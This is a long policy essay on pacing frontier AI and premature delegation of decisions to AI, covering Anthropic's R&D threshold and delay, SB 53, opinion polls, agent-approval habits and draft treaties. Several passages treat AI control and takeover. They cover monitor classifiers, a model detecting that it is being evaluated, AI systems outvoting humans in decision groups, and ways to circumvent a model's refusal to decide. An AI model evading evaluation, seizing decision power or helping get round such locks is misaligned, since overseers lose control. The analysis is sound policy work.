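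An outside evaluator had come close to the same finding five days earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the models of that time posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, close enough to the threshold of 2 to leave room for argument. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

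METR also depended on the company it was checking. Anthropic had the right to redact the review, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and publishing them could worsen the race, but outsiders can't check METR's conclusion without them.

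Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for ambitious security research and deeper tests of whether models have acquired harmful goals. It also calls for logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems. The policy in force until February had a lower threshold, a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

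On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would still delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work fell short. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

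Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not punish the delay. Perhaps a six-week delay hurts companies less than they fear.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if there are six more generations of models before an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each would gain 84 days. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt it alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes, however, that Anthropic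 would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Anthropic's delay is evidence that a leading company can slow down without a rule forcing it to. It is weaker evidence that a company would keep a commitment, because Anthropic wanted this delay, and a commitment matters when the company would rather break it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier temporary slowdown that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", since rivals cannot plan around decisions a company makes as it goes.

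### When the law requires a policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not make materially false statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

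The law lets an outsider punish a company that breaks its safety promises, but it does not stop the company from promising less. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking that policy would therefore not automatically break the law, though lying about it might.

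Enforcement could also make companies' promises vaguer. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A precise promise is easier to quote against the company that made it, so lawyers will prefer an ambiguous one. Cukierman and colleagues noticed the same reluctance to make precise promises among governments that feared the penalty for abandoning an exchange rate.

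The fine is also small. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares in November, about 80,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Bad publicity and employee testimony probably deter companies more than the fine does. Still, requiring companies to explain each change within a month makes it harder for them to weaken a promise quietly. A legislature could go further and require the explanation before the change takes effect.

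Amodei now wants Congress to go further and block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would restore something like Anthropic's old promise, but it would also bind OpenAI and Google. He also opposes overriding stricter state laws with a federal one in most areas, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

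### Trustees and founders

A company can also bind itself by changing who controls it. In 2023, Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees cannot own Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain financially from a profitable but dangerous model. This resembles appointing a central banker who cares less about the next election than the government does.

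Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out how the company would be governed with public shareholders. Fortune reported that month that the trust elects a majority of the board, while a single share, which the seven founders hold through a holding company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

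The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said when it announced the trust that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The company called this a failsafe, since trustees can also make terrible decisions and nobody elects them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

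The trust is better at protecting Anthropic's mission from outside investors than at protecting the public from the company. Together with the founders' votes, it lets Anthropic delay a model without fear that impatient shareholders will replace the board, which may have made the November delay easier, but it does not require a delay. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. If so, the people who could overrule the trust are under the same competitive pressure that the trust is supposed to resist.

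The trustees have little direct power over the safety policy. The board approves changes after consulting them, and their clearest veto is over Risk Reports in which the company justifies a danger by citing its competitors. They could replace directors who weakened the policy, but only after the change had been made.

OpenAI's history suggests that such a power can be hard to use. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. If Anthropic's trustees chose a board that stopped a model most of the staff wanted to build, those employees could also threaten to leave, and could vote their shares to change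 the trust.

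## What people say about AI decisions and what they do

A rule on AI needs people who will defend it, and voters are the largest group who could. In a September 2026 poll by the research centre AP-NORC, about eight in ten American adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Yet programmers who work with AI agents approve nearly every action the agents propose, and some officials and insurers have issued automated decisions that nobody properly read.

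### How the question changes the answer

In the same poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February with "not sure" as an extra option. In that poll, 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent "about the right pace", 2 percent "too slowly" and 16 percent "not sure" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but the extra option seems to have drawn people away from every answer except "too quickly".

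Offering a middle option can have a large effect on how many people appear to favor AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that had recruited people at random. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, which 37 percent did, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34 percent said more good. A politician could therefore quote either 9 or 34 percent as the share of Americans who like AI. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that result does not depend on the wording.

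When surveyed, 73 percent of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most believe the risk exists, but he may be reading too much into the result, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. The AP-NORC question about priorities let people call human control, workers' jobs and innovation all important, so their answers don't measure how much they would give up for any of them.

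Opinion also varies by country. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. But people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Familiarity with AI has evidently not been enough to reassure them, though their countries differ from the others in many ways besides AI use.

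Few polls ask about particular decisions. In late 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, 60 percent of Americans told Pew they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Views on AI in medicine may have softened since. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Americans as divided about AI's effect on health care, but more of them expected AI to do harm than good in education and in their daily lives.

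### Better than politicians, but not in charge

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI, asked more specific questions in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, though not everyone answered every question.

| Statement or choice | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for me than elected representatives | 36.6% |
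| I would most like an AI to make community decisions for us | 3.7% |
| I would most like an AI to explain the issues while we decide | 49.7% |
| I would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting | 33.0% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it is more accurate | 70.6% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate | 65.8% |

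About forty percent of people thought AI could decide better than politicians, but only about 4 percent wanted it to decide for them. The other 96 percent wouldn't necessarily refuse, because they were choosing among several arrangements and half preferred an AI adviser. Only 8.4 percent wanted another human to decide for them, so much of the resistance seems to be to having anyone else decide. The answers also changed when a question mentioned an inconvenience, and a third preferred the AI when faced with a long meeting.

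Most respondents rejected AI sentencing even when told to assume that AI was more accurate. For them, better test results would not be a reason to lift a rule that reserves sentencing for judges.

The share of people who think AI could make better decisions than politicians depends on which politicians they have in mind. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, reports that 58 percent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their "local elected representatives". Zarinah Agnew, who directs the project's research, reports 37 percent when the comparison is with people's government. The two wordings were not randomly assigned within one sample, so the word "local" may not explain the whole difference. In 2025, 28 percent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

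The project recruited its participants online, and two-thirds of the ninth group were under 35. Roser excluded polls of people who had signed up to take surveys because such polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the figure was 3 percent when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel. The large differences between answers to the project's questions are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

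### What users let AI agents do

Americans' worry about AI has hardly changed since 2023, while their use of it has kept growing. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and was 52 percent again in 2026. In their personal lives, the share who used AI daily rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

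These trends are consistent with each other, since a person can ask a chatbot for a recipe and still want a human judge to pass sentence. In the AP-NORC poll, only 10 percent had used AI, or planned to use it, to help decide whom to vote for, which fits what people say about keeping political decisions for themselves.

Programmers provide a closer test, because many now use agents that can delete files or change a working website. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how this changed with experience:

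- New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in more than 40 percent.
- New users interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, meaning the stretches of work between one instruction and the next. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent.

So more automation came with more interruptions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who checks each action beforehand has less need to interrupt. But the difference is small, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often. A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, about 81 percent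 of new users' sessions would have none, compared with 69 percent of experienced users'.

Later figures are harder to reconcile with careful approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if that many were harmless. However, the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. They seem to have paid more attention to what the agent intended to do than to how it would do it.

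Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division of labour in about 400,000 sessions. People made roughly 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate.

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users, by default, to approve each action its agent takes. A second AI program now checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic benefits when its agents work longer without stopping, and it published the 97 percent figure to justify this change. Both are reasons to treat the figure with some care. After the change, users who had never chosen a setting gave the agent more authority by continuing to use the product.

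### Careful people who click "approve"

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about their worries and habits when using AI agents. More than 60 percent were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 68 percent about agents leaking secrets. Yet 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote.

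Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully.

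The sample was not random, and the developers described their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them for finishing suspiciously fast, and five respondents had identified themselves as bots or language models. Researchers who survey people about AI will increasingly have to check that their respondents are human.

More than half of the developers' answers about what would make them give agents more freedom called for limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. This resembles the earlier distinction between a handover that people can reverse in a week and one they cannot reverse at all.

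### When the deciders and the affected are different people

A programmer who approves a bad command may lose their own work, but when officials and insurers approve a bad decision, the harm can fall on someone else.

**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. Parents could get a higher risk score if they didn't have Dutch nationality. An official formally decided each case, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials weren't told why the model had flagged it. There seems to be no reliable figure for how long they spent on each file. Parents who objected could wait years.

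The model was discriminatory, but most of the fault lay with the institution. Officials demanded that families repay a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and a more accurate model would not have changed this ruinous rule. The highest administrative court accepted the officials' reading of the law until 2019. Investigators had also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspected childcare agency, which required no algorithm. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned in January 2021.

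Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a program called Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program divided each person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone had no work for the first 13 fortnights and then earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would treat this person as having hidden A$13,000 of income while unemployed.

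Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff investigated mismatches in income records before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the system could calculate the debt and send the demand with no human review, and people had to prove that they did not owe it. The software calculated average income correctly, but officials and ministers were at fault for using it as proof of debt, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. The government eventually had to abandon about A$1.7 billion in claims against more than 400,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

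**Bulk insurance denials.** In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the American insurer Cigna that matched patients' diagnoses with lists of approved tests. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not prevent care, because patients had already had the tests. The software was again simple, and the company had arranged the work so that a doctor could sign without opening the patient's file.

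Managers can also keep human reviewers while removing their discretion. The health news site STAT reported that staff at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool did not decide coverage, but even if that is true, staff held to such a target would have had little discretion.

None of these systems resembled today's AI, and two did little more than arithmetic or matching. This suggests that oversight in name only results mainly from targets, workloads and who bears the consequences of mistakes. Better AI could remove some of the errors, but it could also make a 1.2-second review easier to defend, since the system would usually be right.

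### Temptation, learning or different people?

National polls and records of use differ mostly because they cover different people and measure different things. Polls sample all adults, including the many who never use AI, while Anthropic's logs come from people who chose to use a coding agent. In the Netherlands and Australia, the people who automated the decisions were not the people who received the letters. So when a ministry delegates a decision, this does not show that citizens were insincere in saying they wanted human control.

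Some of the change among programmers looks like learning. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some of the change may also reflect who keeps using the agent, because users whose agent caused a disaster may quit before their 750th session.

But there are also signs that people are tempted to over-delegate. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something", although being in a hurry is no evidence that a command is safe.

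If trust is learned, people should also check dangerous requests more closely than harmless ones. The developers in Wu's survey did so only partly. They were least likely to approve requests without close review when an agent asked to read secrets (21 percent often did so) and most likely when it asked to reach the internet or outside services (36 percent). But those working where mistakes could injure people were less careful than the rest. Both learning and temptation therefore seem to affect what people approve. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask people which decisions they want to keep, record what the same people later delegate, and check whether the agents had been reliable enough to justify it.

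### Losing influence without deciding to

When Anthropic changed its default, some authority moved to software without each user separately deciding to hand it over. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose influence in a similar way once institutions no longer need people's work. Today a government has to keep enough of its taxpayers, soldiers and officials content because it depends on them.

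If AI does the work, the government can collect its revenue from automated companies and rely on software for administration and defence. Citizens keep every legal right but become easier for the government to ignore. Culture could also change as AI systems write more of what people read, which affects what people ask for. No one in this account has to want the outcome, because each minister or manager only has to choose the cheaper and better option.

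Oil-rich states are a rough comparison. Many political scientists think that governments funded by oil can listen less to their citizens because they depend less on taxes. But Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, so institutions that are already strong can evidently survive when a government depends less on taxes.

The main criticism of the "gradual disempowerment" argument is that it seems to depend on AI first failing people in some other way. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, people who notice their influence slipping can ask those systems to warn them, organise them and draft better laws. Shareholders and voters would still have formal control, with far better advice on how to use it. On this view, the danger is either AI that does not do what people want or a small group that controls it, and the idea of gradual disempowerment adds little to those two concerns.

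That is a good objection to treating the process as inevitable, but it assumes that people could act together. Every company might have a perfectly obedient system and still automate because its rivals do. Users might also see no reason to ask for a warning because they are content with each step, as many who accepted the new default probably are.

### Measuring the loss

Kulveit's argument would be easier to test if someone could measure influence. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes a mathematical model of group decisions that he built with the mathematician Alvin Moon. They look at which coalitions of people and AI systems can settle a decision, and distinguish three ways people could lose that power. Organisations can automate people out of a decision, AI systems can in effect become voting members of the group, or AI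 can control the agenda by choosing which options people see.

Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority vote, so any three can settle a question. If four AI systems join, a majority is five, and the people can still prevail if they all agree. If two more join, a majority is six, so the people can no longer win without support from an AI system, while the six AI systems together can outvote them. Control can therefore pass to the AI systems through a series of small additions.

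Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the systems' authority is. He cares most about the trend, because delegations that are each sensible can still add up to too much. Measuring decision time would have exposed the Cigna reviews at once. Override rates are weaker evidence, partly because they also fall when a system improves.

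All three measures could miss an AI's control over which options people consider. A minister might spend a week weighing five options, reject the one the AI recommended, and never learn that it had left out a sixth. Something similar already happens on a small scale. When Claude Code stopped work on its own, the most common reason, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. The agent decides which approaches to list, though this is often helpful and users can suggest others.

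Boudreaux tries to protect himself by writing down his own ideas before he consults a model. An office could have its staff do the same for a sample of cases, then count how often the option they preferred was missing from the AI's list. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how a new model might affect the way people make decisions. These audits will need records from before and after each delegation, and few organisations may have them. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited what their agents did.

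## Possible rules against premature delegation and how each would fail

A legislature that wants to stop officials from delegating too early has six main options. It can reserve certain decisions for people, let permission to delegate expire, make a ban hard to override, require a licence from an independent body, build locks into the software, or agree limits with other countries. Each could fail under the pressures described so far, but most would fail with some warning.

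An invented case makes the designs easier to compare. A benefits agency has 120,000 overdue claims. Its caseworkers decide 10,000 claims a week, but as many new ones arrive, so the backlog never shrinks. An AI system could clear it in a weekend. In a test on old claims, the system got 4 percent wrong, compared with the caseworkers' 6 percent. The agency asks for permission to let the system decide claims without review until the backlog is gone.

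It is unclear whether this is over-delegation. If the test results hold for the backlog, the system would make 4,800 mistakes and the caseworkers 7,200, and families would get their money much sooner. But the agency doesn't know whether today's claims resemble the old ones, or whether the system's mistakes fall mainly on one kind of claimant. It also has no plan for giving the work back to caseworkers afterwards.

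### Reserving the refusals

A list of reserved decisions would work best here if it covered only part of the job. Like California's law on health insurers, it could require a person to make every refusal but let the system approve claims. Suppose the system would approve 80 percent. It could pay 96,000 overdue claims at once and pass the other 24,000 to staff. Caseworkers would then have only 2,000 new claims to decide each week, leaving them time for 8,000 old ones, so they would clear the backlog in three weeks. The law should also let claimants keep money the system paid them by mistake, because otherwise the agency could pursue them for it later.

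The central bank studies support this design, because the clauses that mattered in them covered specific acts that somebody would notice. A refused claimant gets a letter, and a welfare charity can ask who made the decision.

The agency would most likely evade the law by withholding payment without formally refusing claims. For example, the system could mark doubtful claims "awaiting evidence" and leave them there. An early sign would be a growing number of claims with no decision after, say, 60 days. Staff might also sign the 24,000 refusals in bulk, which records of the time spent on each file would reveal.

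Putting the list in a constitution would protect it from hasty changes by a minister, but would also make it hard to correct. That may be acceptable for the few decisions people want to keep however good AI becomes, such as making laws. It is a poor fit for benefit claims if they are reserved for human staff on grounds of accuracy, because the AI system may already be more accurate.

### Permission that runs out

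Parliament could instead let the system decide every claim for 12 weeks. The permission would then lapse unless the agency could show that the system worked. Germany's open-ended defence exemption shows the risk of omitting an end date, and Utah's prescription pilot shows that a government can tie an AI system's authority to a schedule.

The evidence for renewal could come from caseworkers who decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers. A sample of 1,000 would measure a 4 percent error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, enough to distinguish it from 6 percent. It would be much less precise for small groups. If 2 percent of claimants have irregular earnings, the sample would include about 20 of them. The system could get a quarter of that group's claims wrong and add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. The agency would need a separate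 sample for such a group, which it could draw only after someone had identified the group as one to check.

Renewal would become automatic if the agency let half its caseworkers go. If the permission then lapsed, the remaining staff could decide only 5,000 of the 10,000 claims arriving each week, and the whole backlog would return in 24 weeks. No minister would allow that, whatever the sample showed. The number to watch is therefore how many claims the staff could decide in a week without the system. Parliament could refuse to renew the permission if that number fell below 10,000, but the agency would then have to keep more staff and would lose much of the saving that made delegation attractive.

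An expiry date can also weaken a rule if it applies to the restraint itself. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI that ends after seven years unless renewed, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. Companies that disliked the tests would then only need to prevent a vote on renewal.

### Overrides that take time or money

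A ban could include an exception that requires a delay, a large majority or a public sacrifice. The Philippine savings experiments suggest that an exception need not ruin a commitment if outsiders can check whether it applies.

A 30-day delay would discourage the benefits agency from making a hasty decision, but it would also leave claimants without money for another month. The law could require the agency to make provisional payments to everyone in the backlog before it applies for an override. Those payments could relieve the hardship and, with it, much of the emergency.

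A supermajority requirement would stop a narrow coalition from lifting the ban too early, but it would also let a minority keep the ban after the evidence had changed.

A financial penalty is hard to set, as the worked example of the breach cost showed. If reviewing a claim costs £40, skipping review for the whole backlog saves £4.8 million, so a flat charge of £1 million would not deter the agency. A better rule would make the agency compensate each person the system wrongly refused. The agency would then pay more for using a less accurate system, provided that somebody found the mistakes.

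Some override rules look stronger than they are. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres that would last until Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium" (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). The requirement for express termination would make an accidental or hidden repeal harder, but a later Congress could still end the moratorium by an ordinary vote.

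Overrides most often fail by becoming routine. If the agency asks for a second suspension for the same reasons as the first, it is probably using the backlog as a permanent excuse.

### A licence from an independent body

A regulator could test the claims system itself and license it for a limited purpose, such as claims below a certain sum. Amador and colleagues' model supports this, because officials need less discretion when someone they can't influence can verify the facts. According to the research on central banks, the regulator's head also needs protection from dismissal.

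The Senate bill also includes a form of licensing, under which developers could not deploy an advanced system until it met the programme's criteria, according to PYMNTS. But the programme would be part of the Department of Energy, whose head the president can dismiss at will, so it would give little protection against a president who wanted the systems deployed.

A regulator can also lose access to the AI systems it regulates. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government's AI testing institute (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Late access to models and unfilled posts would be early signs that a licensing body was losing its power.

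Even with access, tests may mislead. When the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85 percent of runs that it was being examined (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A regulator would do better to check claims against the agency's ordinary work than rely on a special examination.

The regulator might also be too cautious. Newspapers would blame it if a system it had licensed refused a dying claimant, but probably not if claims were delayed because it had licensed nothing. If it keeps rejecting systems that beat caseworkers in its own tests, it has become the kind of obstacle Adelstein fears.

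### Locks in the software

Engineers could build the claims system so that it cannot refuse a claim until a caseworker enters a personal code. Coded locks stayed on nuclear weapons for decades even though the military disliked them, partly because they also guarded against theft. A personal code would likewise help the agency prevent fraud, so managers would have their own reason to keep it.

A supplier could go further and train the model to decline to make final decisions. When asked to refuse a claim, it would give a recommendation and request a human decision. But the agency could easily get around this by asking the model to score each claim from 0 to 10 for likely eligibility, then writing a short program that refuses every claim below 5. Nothing in the model's instructions would show that its scores were being used as decisions. The agency could also switch to another supplier, or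 retrain a model whose files anyone can download.

Some of this would be visible early in the logs. Codes might arrive faster than anyone could read a file, or a new program might appear between the model and the payment system. Asking the supplier for a version of the model that doesn't decline would be an even clearer sign.

Someone must also be able to remove the restriction. If Parliament lawfully votes to let AI refuse claims, a model that still declined to do so would undermine the human authority it was supposed to protect. But anyone able to retrain the model after a lawful vote could also retrain it without one.

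### Agreements between countries

An international agreement would do little for the benefits agency. No rival gains an advantage when a country pays its claimants late, so a minister who cited competition with China to justify delegating benefits decisions would probably be making an excuse. Agreements matter more for weapons and AI research, where each side may hold back only if it expects the other to. The partial vote in Hauser and colleagues' game suggests that an agreement could fail if it left out any important player.

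An international agreement against premature delegation could fail because members cheat secretly or leave as a crisis approaches. Early signs would be postponed inspections and disputes over which rooms inspectors may enter. Inspectors can check how countries build AI more easily than how they use it, because they can count chips but can't see whether an official has thought about a file.

### Three proposals as written

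Three current proposals concentrate on AI developers. None of them would reserve a benefit claim for a person.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | How it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and any system with a "precursor" trait, plus a pause on other advanced development | A new federal department and the courts | The ban has no end date, and the pause ends once the department has rules and a review process |
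| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some AI research | The United States and China, with force as a last resort | It has no end date, but members can amend it or withdraw |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing specific yet | Nobody named yet | Not stated |

**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in September 2026. Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a user could easily modify to do so (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution.

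The bill also lists six precursor traits and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing systems. The sponsors may want that, but lobbyists would then mainly target the definition of a precursor trait, and a future Congress could gut the ban by editing the list.

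The pause is also weak because it depends on the president. One who wanted rapid development could appoint a secretary who wrote lax rules within a month, while one who opposed AI could prolong the pause by never finishing the rules. A deadline and minimum standards in the statute would limit both. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, a term the present bill uses once and never defines.

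**MIRI's draft agreement.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to prevent advanced AI from destroying humanity. Its annotated draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit somewhat below what developers used for some leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

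Under the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared and monitored building, to prevent secret training. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. But they cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years of such progress, the same chips could match the result of that two-year run in about 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research, a step they call controversial and "normally a bad idea".

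The agreement's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. A surprise inspection would need the council's consent, so either country could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could have used its veto to block a complaint about germ weapons. Both would still gather their own intelligence. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could act alone, first with measures such as sanctions and eventually with cyberattacks or military strikes. The agreement between the two strongest members would therefore depend largely on the threat of attack.

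The draft handles emergencies better than Germany's debt brake does. The head of its technical body could change limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Withdrawal would take 12 months, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. The draft is a much stronger commitment than the landmine convention, so governments may be much less willing to sign it.

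Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. The draft's articles on revision and duration do not include these conditions, so either country could veto an end to the halt even if they were met.

The draft may also be too late in one respect. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic told investors in November that it had reached its own threshold for AI that accelerates research.

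**The Manchester Compact.** Burnham's proposal has no treaty text yet. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The benefits agency could satisfy the first guardrail with an off switch while its system still decided every claim.

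*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that the Manchester summit follows in November 2027. A useful early test will be whether the standards name anyone who can find a country in breach. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Yet in September both countries, along with every other G20 member, backed an American framework for light regulation (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026).

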